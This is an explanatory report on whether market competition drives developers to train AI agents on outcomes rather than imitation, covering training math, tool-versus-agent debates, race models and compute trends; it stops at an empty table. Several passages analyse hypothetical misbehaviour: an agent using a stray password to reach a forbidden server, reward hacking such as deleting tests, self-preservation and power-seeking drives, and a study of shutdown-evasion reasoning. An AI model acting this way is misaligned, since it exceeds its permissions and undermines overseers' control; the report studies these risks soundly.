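# Competitive Pressure to Train AI Agents on Outcomes When Imitation Would Suffice

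## Imitation training, outcome training and the question between them

Developers train AI language models in two broad ways, by having a model copy examples or by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Writers on AI safety have mostly worried about the second, because a developer who rewards only results may end up with a system whose habits help with almost any result, such as gathering resources or staying switched on. Some of them also worry that competition pushes developers toward rewards even for work that a copying system could do well enough. Whether it does is partly a question about machine learning and partly one about markets, and both depend on how the two kinds of training affect a model.

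### One bug, two ways of learning to fix it

A programmer fixing a reported bug in a Python library has the bug report, the library's code and a suite of automated tests. A few of the tests fail because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed; the rest already pass and must keep passing. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on thousands of tasks like this, first by imitation and then by reward.

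For the copying, two stronger models worked on each bug between three and twelve times in an isolated copy of the software, opening files, editing them, running tests and reading the error messages. The researchers logged every step. They threw away the attempts that failed, the very long or garbled ones, and all attempts at bugs that the stronger models always or never fixed. About 12,600 logs remained. The smaller model then learned to reproduce them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which means that training made this quantity, the next-token loss, as small as it could:

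$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t \,\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the bug report with its instructions, $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the log, and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the log before token $t$. The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the token that came next. The switch $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the stronger model wrote and 0 for tokens the computer sent back, such as error messages, which Song and colleagues did not want to train the model to predict. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds about 2.3. The formula has no term for whether the bug was fixed.

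Imitation training is training a model to reproduce examples, whether human text or another model's outputs. The biggest instance is pretraining, the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a smaller, more carefully chosen set. Training on examples from another, usually stronger, model (the teacher) is called distillation, which is what Song and colleagues did.

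In the reward stage there was no log to copy. The model made four attempts of its own at each bug. A rollout is one such complete attempt, from instruction to final result. A rollout earned a reward of 1 if its patch passed every test and 0 if it did not, with half marks for a working patch that the researchers had to force out when time or steps ran out. The simplest rule for learning from such scores is REINFORCE, from 1992, which Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, set out for language models. As an update to the parameters it reads:

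$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is one rollout that the model produced, and $R(\tau)$ is its reward. The term $\log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the log-probability the model assigns to what it wrote in that rollout, which is the same sum as in the imitation loss but without the minus sign. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of parameter change that raises this sum fastest, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. The update therefore makes a successful rollout more likely, while a failure with a reward of 0 leaves the parameters unchanged.

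Song and colleagues replaced $R$ with the rollout's reward minus the average reward of the other three attempts at the same bug, so the model learns from failures too. If one attempt in four passes, it gets a weight of 1 and each failure gets −1/3. If two pass, the weights are 2/3 and −2/3. If all four pass, or all four fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug.

Outcome training is reinforcement learning in which developers score a model's own attempts by their results and make the successful ones more likely. Like imitation training, it raises the log-probability of a piece of text. Imitation training uses text that someone else wrote and weights every token equally, while outcome training uses text the model wrote and weights it by the result. Every token in an attempt shares the same weight, so when a coding attempt passes its test, an unnecessary step is reinforced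 as much as the edit that fixed the bug.

The model was tested after each stage on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 Python projects. It fixed 57.8 percent of the bugs (289) after copying and 61.4 percent (307) after the reward stage. The original model had fixed 6.2 percent, though in different surrounding software. A much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, went from 27.6 to 33.4 percent in the reward stage. These figures count single attempts. Researchers also report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, and the reward-trained model's pass@8 was 76.2 percent. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-tool company Cursor, says that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark after finding that leading models could produce some of the fixes from memory. That casts doubt on the absolute scores more than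 on the comparison between stages, since both stages started from the same model.

### When copying contains rewards

Most of the improvement came from copying, but outcomes had already shaped the examples, because Song and colleagues had run the tests on every log and kept only the successes. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), which introduced the SWE-Gym set of training tasks, calls fine-tuning on successes alone "rejection sampling fine-tuning" or filtered behavior cloning. In *SWE-smith* (2025), a strong model also attempts the tasks, and the student model is trained only on the attempts that resolved them.

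Filtered copying is mathematically nearer to outcome training than it looks. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) contains a short proof, after earlier work by Qin and Springenberg. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be whatever model or person produced the examples, and suppose that it could have produced anything the student might write. The student's expected reward $J(\theta)$ is then an average over those examples, in which each one counts in proportion to the ratio $u = \pi_\theta(\tau)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$. For any positive number, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Substituting gives

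$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(\tau)\log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + C$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over examples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reward is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and $C$ collects the terms that do not depend on $\theta$. The average on the right is the filtered-copying objective, so a developer who trains on successes is pushing up a floor under the expected reward. The floor touches the true value only where student and source agree ($u = 1$) and drops away from it as they diverge. Le Roux and colleagues describe the practical price of discarding failures. Hard problems yield few successes to copy, the computation spent on failed attempts goes to waste, and the model stays close to its source until somebody generates new attempts.

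It makes sense to sort these cases by who made the attempts. Training a model on its own successful attempts, perhaps over several rounds, is a mild form of outcome training, while training it on a teacher's attempts is distillation. If the teacher learned its skill from rewards, the student copies text that shows the teacher's reward-trained habits, even though the student's own loss contains no reward. Imitation may well be enough for a single company to build a good coding model, but that does not mean it would have been enough for the industry, because someone first had to train that teacher.

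### Acting, and being trained on results

The word "agent" can imply both that a system acts and that its developer trained it on results, but the coding example shows that these are separate properties. Here, a tool AI gives information or plans and leaves the action to people, while an agent AI takes actions itself, however it was trained. All four combinations exist. A pretrained model that finishes a sentence is a tool AI built by imitation. A model that learned from automatically checked mathematics problems and prints solutions for people to read is a tool AI built by outcome training. Song and colleagues' coder was already an agent AI after the copying stage alone, since it opened files, changed code, ran tests and chose when to submit. After the reward stage, it was an agent AI with both kinds of training.

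A model that only imitates text can still act. A log of somebody's actions is text, so a model continuing the log may predict a command, and if software passes that command to a terminal, the command runs. A commenter on the forum post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* gives an everyday example. A pretrained model may complete "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat, and if the model has tools, that completion becomes a step toward a goal.

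Much of the literature treats the two questions as one. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* discusses agents and reinforcement learning together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. But it also divides agency into three parts that come in degrees: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to the system. Affordances depend largely on the software and permissions that people give a model, which they can change without any training. If the choice between imitation and rewards affects safety, it presumably does so through goal-directedness.

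### Why results are suspect

An instrumental drive is a tendency to seek things useful for almost any goal, such as resources, access or continued operation. The suspicion that outcome training produces such drives comes from the way it updates the model. Suppose a model finds a stray password during a rollout, uses it to reach a server it was not meant to reach, and passes the tests. The update reinforces the break-in along with the debugging. Extra access helps with far more tasks than knowing how to repair a date parser does, so over thousands of varied tasks, training could reinforce such broadly useful actions the most. Bengio and colleagues expect sufficiently intelligent goal-seeking systems to develop self-preservation and power-seeking in this way. They doubt that a penalty for bad behavior would prevent it, because nobody knows how to write a program that distinguishes acceptable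 from unacceptable means in every case. A related and more familiar problem is reward hacking, which is earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Song and colleagues blocked two commands that display a project's history, since the history could contain the real fix. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), from the research organization Ought, argued for supervising a system's steps of reasoning instead of its final results, partly out of concern that systems would game outcome measures.

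Imitation training does not encourage an agent to use a stolen password unless the examples contain stolen passwords. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a system that gained total control over humanity and let it die out would be a very poor imitation of a human, because no human has ever had such control and very few would let humanity die out if they did. The argument is persuasive but fairly narrow. It concerns extinction and leaves room for smaller misdeeds. Bengio and colleagues point out that people preserve themselves, deceive and seek power, and that models learn from what people write. The argument also covers only imitation of people, so it does not apply to a student model that copies a reward-trained teacher.

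### Needed, or merely profitable

Two claims about outcome training are easy to confuse. The first, the necessity claim, is that AI cannot reach high capability without it. Steven Byrnes argues for a version of this in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. Byrnes sees only two workable explanations for how an AI could found companies or invent new sciences. It could imitate skilled humans, or it could search for actions that bring about a desired future. Byrnes attributes nearly all the abilities of current language models to imitation, but thinks imitation can never take a system far beyond its human data. If millions of language models were sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep in order to build up science. Byrnes argues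 that only testing those ideas against results would stop errors from piling up.

Bengio and colleagues think imitation might go further than that. A model learns from nearly everybody's writing rather than one person's, and it can work fast, use tools and run in many copies at once. This is a good reason to expect imitators to outdo any single human. It less clearly answers the sealed box, which is about open-ended discovery. One commenter on Byrnes's post replied to that more directly, arguing that a really good imitation of humans would include the way humans invent things.

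The economic claim is that developers will use outcome training because it is profitable, whether or not it is needed. This claim does not depend on any of the above. If it is right, the market could lead developers to build capable systems that have instrumental drives, even though intelligence does not require those drives.

In this report, imitation "suffices" when it produces a model good enough for the buyer's task, unless the text says otherwise. A stricter definition would require the model to equal the best system available. A company whose engineers read every patch anyway may be happy with a model that fixes 289 bugs out of 500, but under the stricter definition that model no longer suffices once a rival fixes 307. The economic claim is interesting mainly under the looser definition, because a developer whose imitation-trained model already matched the best would have little reason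 to pay for training on rewards.

For competition to lead from there to instrumental drives, four links have to hold.

1. Imitation suffices for some valuable work. If it sufficed for none, developers would be using outcome training because they had to, and the necessity claim would cover the case.

2. Outcome training still pays more. Buyers who have enough accuracy may pay for something else. Cursor's rewards for its Composer 2 model covered coding style and communication as well as correctness, and a penalty on length taught the model to finish easy requests quickly. The extra revenue also has to exceed the cost of all those rollouts.

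3. Competitors therefore adopt it. Reinforcement learning has taken up a growing amount of training compute since 2024 (training compute is the arithmetic spent on training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP), but the "therefore" needs its own evidence. Bengio and colleagues write that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic and autonomous systems. That is a point about demand for systems that act, and distillation can supply some of those.

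4. Outcome training produces instrumental drives, and does so in the form that developers really use.

The evidence on the fourth link doesn't fit the theory neatly. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 prompts to 16 successive versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, and had a second model judge whether each answer contained worrying reasoning, such as about evading shutdown or making copies of itself. The rate was 25.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 38.2 percent after a round of training on preferred and rejected answers, before any outcome training began. During outcome training it rose to a peak of 46.1 percent, then fell to 11.8 percent. The study tested only one small model, and it measured what the model wrote, not what it would do with access to a terminal and a password. The judging was also shaky,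 as a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 percent of the answers at the peak, though on 88 percent at the end.

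## Theory: why agents were expected to displace tools

People were arguing over whether markets would favor AI agents years before capable language models existed to test the argument. The debate grew after a proposal to do without agents, and in much of what followed, writers tried to explain why nobody would stick to it. Most of them focused on whether a person or the machine takes the action, and said less about how developers would train the machine.

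### Advice without action

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which people had repeatedly asked to review the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit worried about future AI. The Institute expected a very advanced AI to have a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, and to remake the world in whatever way scored highest. It wanted to work out in advance which functions would be harmless. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that ordinary software does nothing of the kind. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. The program has no reason to trick anyone into taking the route. (Karnofsky posted the piece on the forum LessWrong on May 11, 2012. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to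 Be Agent AIs* dates it a year too late.)

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two short programs that both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity P, given a fixed body of data D. The tool then prints that action for a person to read, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, whereas the agent carries it out. Programmers can choose the tool whenever they can separate calculating an action from executing it. Karnofsky thought they nearly always could, since practically all software already worked that way.

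Karnofsky responded to several objections. Some people expected advanced AI to come from a program that rewrites itself, and thought such a program would have to be an agent. He answered that engineers could put a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool at the end. Others pointed out that a tool would need to gather data, which is an action. He replied that a tool could treat its data as given and print a request for more, and that people could let it proceed without their approval, one area at a time, once it had proved reliable there. The remaining objection was that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. Karnofsky didn't really dispute that, but he argued that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the right response was security against such people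 rather than a theory of harmless utility functions.

According to the economic claim, an ordinary company with competitors would build the agent, but that answer treats the builder as a rogue.

The forum post *Tools want to become agents* argued that, for almost any goal, a clever enough tool might recommend that its owner turn it into an agent with that goal. A good plan uses the most effective resources available, and the tool is one of its owner's most effective resources. Some commenters were unconvinced. One wrote that Google Maps does not answer a question about Tunbridge Wells with the route to Timbuktu. The argument does seem to need a tool that searches over very open-ended plans, and the post gives no worked example of one. Another commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool slightly more of an agent every time it seemed like a good idea.

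Language models only partly fit Karnofsky's scheme. Software can still print a model's command instead of running it, but the first step no longer contains a P that a programmer wrote down and can read. What a model is inclined to pursue comes from its training and affects its advice as well as its actions. A model that learned during outcome training to make tests pass by any means might print a patch that deletes the tests. Having a person apply the patch gives them a chance to notice the deletion, but it does not change what the model learned.

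### What a human check costs

Half of Gwern's reply to Karnofsky is about economics, and speed is the clearest part of it. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the most a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If a part that takes a share $p$ of the total time becomes $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

Gwern's example is a trading algorithm whose human overseer accounts for 50 percent of the delay in each decision. Here $p$ is 0.5, so $S$ approaches 2 as $k$ grows. However good the algorithm becomes, the firm cannot fully double its speed while the overseer stays.

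By the same arithmetic, if the human overseer and the machine each take one second at first, the overseer accounts for a larger share of the total time as the machine gets faster.

| Machine speeds up by | Time with the overseer | Time without | Gain from removing the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 2 seconds | 1 second | 2 times faster |
| 10 | 1.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 11 times faster |
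| 100 | 1.01 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 101 times faster |

Gwern points out that a firm in the situation shown in the bottom row might replace the person with an AI that is worse in several other respects. Gwern also thinks that people who check an AI's work eventually stop catching errors and start adding them. In "advanced chess", which is played with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, such as a slip of the mouse.

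How far this applies to other work depends on how much the delay matters. Gwern applies Amdahl's law to the time one decision takes. A software company that wants more patches per day can pay more reviewers without making any single review faster. For slow decisions, the delay hardly matters. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts that competition will lead people to give AI systems "tactical" decisions such as missile guidance and financial trading. He expects people to keep control of strategy, because a system able to make excellent decisions can also offer a menu of excellent options. The formula supports this, since removing a board that takes a day to approve a year-long plan saves only about 0.3 percent of the time. A plan that people approve slowly can also include fast reactions, as US nuclear strategy does.

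Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to persist. That seems right for trading and for much else. But the speed argument, which rests on Amdahl's law, doesn't depend on how the agent was trained. An agent trained entirely on logs of human work removes the overseer's delay just as well as one trained on rewards. The argument therefore gives firms a reason to want agents, but no particular reason to train them on outcomes.

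One of Gwern's cases is a change in how YouTube trained its video recommender. YouTube moved from a model that predicted what a user would watch next to one that learned with REINFORCE, the basic rule for learning from rewards. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher said the new model took account of the later effects of a recommendation, which a predictor ignores, and called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The old model was presumably good enough to run a very large business, so this comes close to a case in which imitation sufficed and outcome training still worked better. It is also a mild example of the worry about rewards. The researcher said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state", which means the system did better partly by changing what people watched.

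### Choosing what to learn from

In the more ambitious half of the essay, Gwern argues that agents will be better even at tasks that don't require acting in the world, because learning involves choices, and a system that makes those choices well will learn more.

A program that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find a cutoff between 0 and 1, such as the dose at which a drug begins to work, and can test whether any dose is above or below it. If the doses are random, the program needs roughly $1/\varepsilon$ tests to place the cutoff within $\varepsilon$, or about 1,000 for an accuracy of one in a thousand. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, or 10. Gwern cites theoretical results with this pattern and extends the idea to how long a program works on a hard input, which photos it asks people to label,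 how large a step it takes in training and how engineers design the network.

Testing the middle of the range, however, is a fixed rule. The program can follow it without being rewarded for results, and has no tendency to look for anything besides the cutoff. Gwern even counts attention, the mechanism by which a network gives some parts of its input more weight than others, as a kind of action. Modern language models learn to use attention during plain next-token prediction. On a definition this broad, a model that has only ever imitated text already has a good deal of useful "agency", and its developer gets those benefits without running any rollouts.

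AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a better case. It first trained by imitation, learning to predict the next move in records of human games. Then it played against itself, which according to Gwern took it from professional to superhuman level. Self-play changed the goal from matching human moves to winning, and at the same time took the program into positions that appeared nowhere in the human records.

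Gwern uses the ladder, a long chase across the Go board, to illustrate why new positions matter. Good players do not play out a hopeless ladder, so their games give an imitator few examples of how to respond to one, and an opponent can exploit the gap. One such gap can spoil every later step. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and that its first mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation where it gets every later step wrong. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of bad steps is then roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, a 100-step task contains about 5 bad steps on average and a 200-step task about 19, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 for a system that recovers at once. This is a worst case, and an imitator may be able to learn recovery from logs like the ones Song and colleagues used, in which stronger models read error messages and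 carried on. Still, the calculation is a reason to expect imitation to fall behind most on long tasks.

Go suits outcome training about as well as any task could. A computer can easily play millions of games, and the rules determine who won. A legal brief or a sales email has neither advantage. Most people also didn't need what the second stage of training added. An imitator of professional strength would have been more than good enough to play against nearly any amateur, but DeepMind wanted to beat the best players in the world. AlphaGo provides very little evidence about instrumental drives, because it could only make legal moves on a Go board.

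### An agent can always do nothing

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can decline to act and simply give its answer. Write $V(\pi)$ for the average value of a way of behaving $\pi$, and compare the best behavior open to each:

$$\max_{\pi \,\in\, \Pi_{\text{agent}}} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \,\in\, \Pi_{\text{tool}}} V(\pi)$$

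The set on the left contains the set on the right, and adding options never makes the best option worse, so the claim is mathematically correct.

The argument compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but a developer has to find a good one with limited data. Gwern acknowledges this by assuming enough data for the agent to learn when to stop acting. This assumption matters because more options help only if the developer has enough data to test them. Suppose one tool-like behavior has a true average score of 0 and 99 other kinds of action all average −1. A developer tries each once, with scores that vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and keeps whichever scored highest. About nine times in ten, that will be one of the 99 worse ones, because among so many, some will score well by chance. If the developer instead tries each a hundred times and averages the scores,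 this mistake almost never happens.

Gwern's other assumption is that the agent will be used long enough for its later gains to outweigh its losses from exploration. Suppose it needs 20 trials to learn a useful action, loses 5 on each, and gains 1 on every task afterward. It breaks even on the 120th task. If the job comes up 50 times a year in one small firm, and experience can't be pooled across customers, the tool would be the better purchase for more than two years.

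Some buyers also care about what a system can do, apart from what it does. An agent that chooses not to use the controls produces the same output as a tool that has no access to them. A hospital might reasonably pay extra for the tool, and $V$ as Gwern uses it does not capture that preference.

The inequality implies nothing about an agent's drives. Many different systems can reach the same top score, and where action doesn't help, the agent that ties with the tool takes no action at all. The proof also doesn't depend on training, since the larger set includes agents that learned by imitation as well as those that learned from rewards. If $V$ ignored theft and passwords were accessible, the highest-scoring agent might well steal. But that would follow from the scoring and the accessible passwords, and it would have to be shown separately.

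### How much of the work prediction does

Gwern calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. A robot arm moving at random almost never grips anything, so a system that starts with random movements has almost no successes to learn from.

Language models face the same difficulty. Under the scoring rule Song and colleagues used, a model learns from four attempts at a bug only if their scores differ. Suppose each attempt either passes or fails. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts gets mixed results on about 0.4 percent of such bugs, while one that succeeds half the time gets them on 87.5 percent. Imitation raises a model's success rate from the first level to something like the second. In practice, a developer with a hard task therefore chooses whether to add outcome training to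 a model that has already imitated a great deal. The rival in the economic argument is a company that stops after imitation.

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a pretrained model to a forklift. A champion strongwoman can carry far more than Barak can, but Barak driving a forklift can carry more than the champion. The strength belongs to the person and machine together, and Barak proposes treating intelligence the same way. A pretrained model can add intelligence to whatever agent uses it, whether a person or another AI, including one made by fine-tuning the same model. In a comment under the post, Barak estimated that pretraining accounts for 99.9 percent of the computation behind a model such as GPT-3.5. He argued that nobody could give a model 3.6 trillion training steps by having it act and wait for a reward each time.

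Barak expected people to build agents on top of the predictor, and did not predict that tools would beat agents in the market. The argument changes the kind of future to plan for. If most of the intelligence sits in a model that many agents can share, a world of many competing agents becomes more likely than a world with one dominant agent. Barak thought a world of many agents would be different, but not necessarily safer.

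The 99.9 percent figure dates from 2023, and reinforcement learning has grown since. Even where imitation still takes most of the computation, its share is a poor measure of its influence on what a system does. A short stage of outcome training might determine what a model tries to do with abilities it acquired by imitation. One commenter on the post wrote that prediction yields a system that people can very easily turn into an agent, and that competition pushes them to do so.

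Drexler argues that people pay for services, such as a translation, a spacecraft design or a safe drive home, and that no single service needs every ability at once. A general ability to develop new services would therefore be worth as much as a general agent. Drexler calls this model "comprehensive AI services". Developers could test the components separately, have independent systems criticize one another's proposals, and keep the systems that build products apart from the products themselves. Drexler finds "no compelling, practical motivation" for also building a self-modifying general agent.

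Drexler's report presents reinforcement learning as a welcome way to make components. A vision system or a circuit-design system could learn from rewards and still have a narrow, bounded job. If so, outcome training could spread through the whole industry without producing the far-sighted agents that safety researchers fear. Competition would still push developers toward outcome training, but that training might not give systems instrumental drives.

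One of Drexler's supporting arguments has aged badly. Drexler saw little advantage in training a single system on very different tasks, and doubted that applying reinforcement learning to one system was the best way to produce both witty conversation and skillful driving. Today a single language model converses, translates and writes software, and developers adapt it to new jobs. Its breadth came mainly from imitating a huge range of text, so Drexler's doubts about reinforcement learning as a route to breadth look better than the expectation that components would stay specialized. Drexler also admitted that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that somebody will probably build general agents unless others prevent it. Drexler worried in particular about people who set a system to make as much money as possible.

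### Planners by demand

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the incentive to build agents as part of a longer argument about catastrophe. The paper concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans toward objectives, using a model of the world. They also have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, roughly an understanding of what power over people and their surroundings would make possible. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build such systems, mainly because planning and strategic awareness will be "either necessary or very helpful" for many of the tasks people want done.

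That phrase covers both the necessity claim and the economic claim as applied to planning, and Carlsmith's case for strong incentives holds under either one. The difference affects what anyone could do about those incentives, because a rule or a tax can offset an advantage but cannot supply a capability that systems without planning lack. Carlsmith also mentions that the expectation could fail if collections of specialized systems did most of the work, much as Drexler expects, or if neural networks did it without being planners in the relevant sense.

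Incentives are only one premise of Carlsmith's argument, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists the others in a table. The argument also requires that planners that would never seek power in unintended ways be much harder to build than planners that would, but that developers would still find attractive to deploy. Some of those systems must then actually seek power, on a scale that permanently disempowers humanity. Carlsmith uses market demand to explain only why the systems exist, so the difficulty of controlling their objectives has to explain why some would seek power on that scale.

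### A race in which caution costs speed

Unlike these writers, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out how competitors respond to one another, using a short mathematical model. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), published in *AI and Society* in 2016, describes $n$ teams trying to be the first to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

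A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

The simplest version has teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. Suppose they have all settled on the same $s$ and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\delta$. Its chance of winning goes up by $\delta/\mu$. Beating a rival is worth $se$ to it, because its own win is worth $s$ on average and the rival's is worth $s(1-e)$. The benefit is therefore $\delta s e/\mu$. Against that, the team would have won anyway one time in $n$, and in those cases it has added $\delta$ to the risk of disaster, which costs $\delta/n$. The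 two balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if $\mu$ is at least $en$. More teams and more enmity both lower $s$. A larger $\mu$ raises it, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

The authors solve two more versions, in which teams know their own capability or know everybody's. Putting $\mu = 2$ into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

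| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Unexpectedly, information raises the risk. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When teams know everybody's capability, the leader has little room for caution if its lead over the runner-up is narrow. Knowing only one's own capability can still be riskier than knowing everybody's. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and $\mu = 1$, the risk is 56 percent in the first case and 42 percent in the second. Extra teams can also lower the risk in one situation. If teams know only their own capability and $\mu$ is 5, going from two teams to five at enmity 0.5 lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams gamble and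 a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

AI companies publish benchmark scores with most of their releases, so they are probably closer to the bottom row than the top. But the model may not apply to outcome training. It assumes that taking risks makes a company faster and that less safety means more disasters, and both assumptions are disputed for outcome training. It also assumes that only one company can win. A company that comes second in AI still has customers, so a model of the economic claim needs to let firms share a market.

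### Two firms, one market

The following game does that, with illustrative numbers. Two firms sell imitation-trained agents that are good enough for their customers, and they split a market worth 100 equally. Outcome training costs 10. If only one firm pays for it, that firm's share rises to 70. If both do, each still has 50.

If neither firm trains on outcomes, each earns 50. If only one does, it earns 70 − 10 = 60 and its rival earns 30. If both do, each earns 50 − 10 = 40. Each firm therefore earns 10 more by training on outcomes, whatever its rival does. This creates a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms train and earn 40, though each would have earned 50 if neither had.

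A monopolist with the same customers would earn 90 with outcome training and 100 without it, so it would not train on outcomes. The pressure in this example comes entirely from the chance to take customers from a competitor. The game also assumes a fixed market size. If better agents brought in enough new business to raise the market's value to 120, each firm would earn 60 − 10 = 50 after training, and neither would be worse off than before.

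Fairly small changes to the payoffs reverse the result:

| Version | Each firm, if neither trains | Lone adopter | Lone adopter's rival | Each firm, if both train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 50 | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Buyers gain nothing from extra quality | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Expected liability of 15 per adopter | 50 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Rival makes a perfect copy for 2 | 50 | 40 | 48 | 40 |

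In the second row, customers have no use for a better model, so the market stays evenly split and the adopter wastes 10. Training can be a loss even when some customers would switch. A lone adopter needs a share above 60 to gain from training, so if the better model attracted only 8 extra points of the market, neither firm would train one.

In the third row, each adopter expects to pay 15 for harm its agent causes. A lone adopter then earns 45, less than the 50 it had before. A firm whose rival has already trained earns 25 if it also trains and 30 if it doesn't. Any expected payment above 10 would make training unprofitable in both cases, because training shifts 20 of the market and costs 10. Laws that make developers pay for harm could in principle create this expectation, provided that courts can trace the harm to the developer and the developer expects them to do so.

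Now suppose that the firms first decide whether to train, and that a firm that held back can then copy its rival's model by distillation at a cost of 2. If the leader's market share after copying is $L$, it earns $L - 10$, compared with 50 if neither firm trains, so training is profitable only if $L$ is above 60. With a perfect copy, $L$ is 50, so the leader earns 40 and the copier 48. Both earn less than if neither had trained, so neither has a reason to start.

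The option to copy changes little if the copies are poor. A firm whose rival has trained gets $98 - L$ by copying and 40 by training too, so it prefers to train when $L$ is above 58. Between 58 and 60, each firm trains only if it expects the other to. Above 60, training is again the better choice whatever the rival does, and both firms are back in the original trap. A leader might keep that much because copies arrive months late, lack some of the original's skill, or come after customers have built their products around the leader's model. Developers do copy one another's models, so their incentive to train depends partly on how well those copies work.

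In all these versions, the firms choose outcome training for its effect on sales, and the payoffs don't include instrumental drives. If the training produces such drives, they are a side effect that neither firm considered in its decision. A firm that copies, at a cost of 2 instead of 10, may end up with them too.

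## Compute disclosures: how far reinforcement learning grew from 2024 to 2026

Real developers decide how much outcome training to do, unlike the firms in the two-firm game, for which it was a single purchase at a fixed price. Developers began doing far more of it after September 2024, when OpenAI previewed o1, its first "reasoning model". Such a model learns through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers. Until then, pretraining typically used about a hundred times as much compute as all later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). By early 2026, xAI and Cursor had each indicated that the later training of one of their models had used about as much compute as pretraining, or more.

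Developers disclose very little about how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. Many of the public figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI development. The philosopher Toby Ord inferred others in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) from charts that companies showed at product launches. The table gives the main figures and each model's release date.

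| Date | Model | Reinforcement-learning compute | How it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
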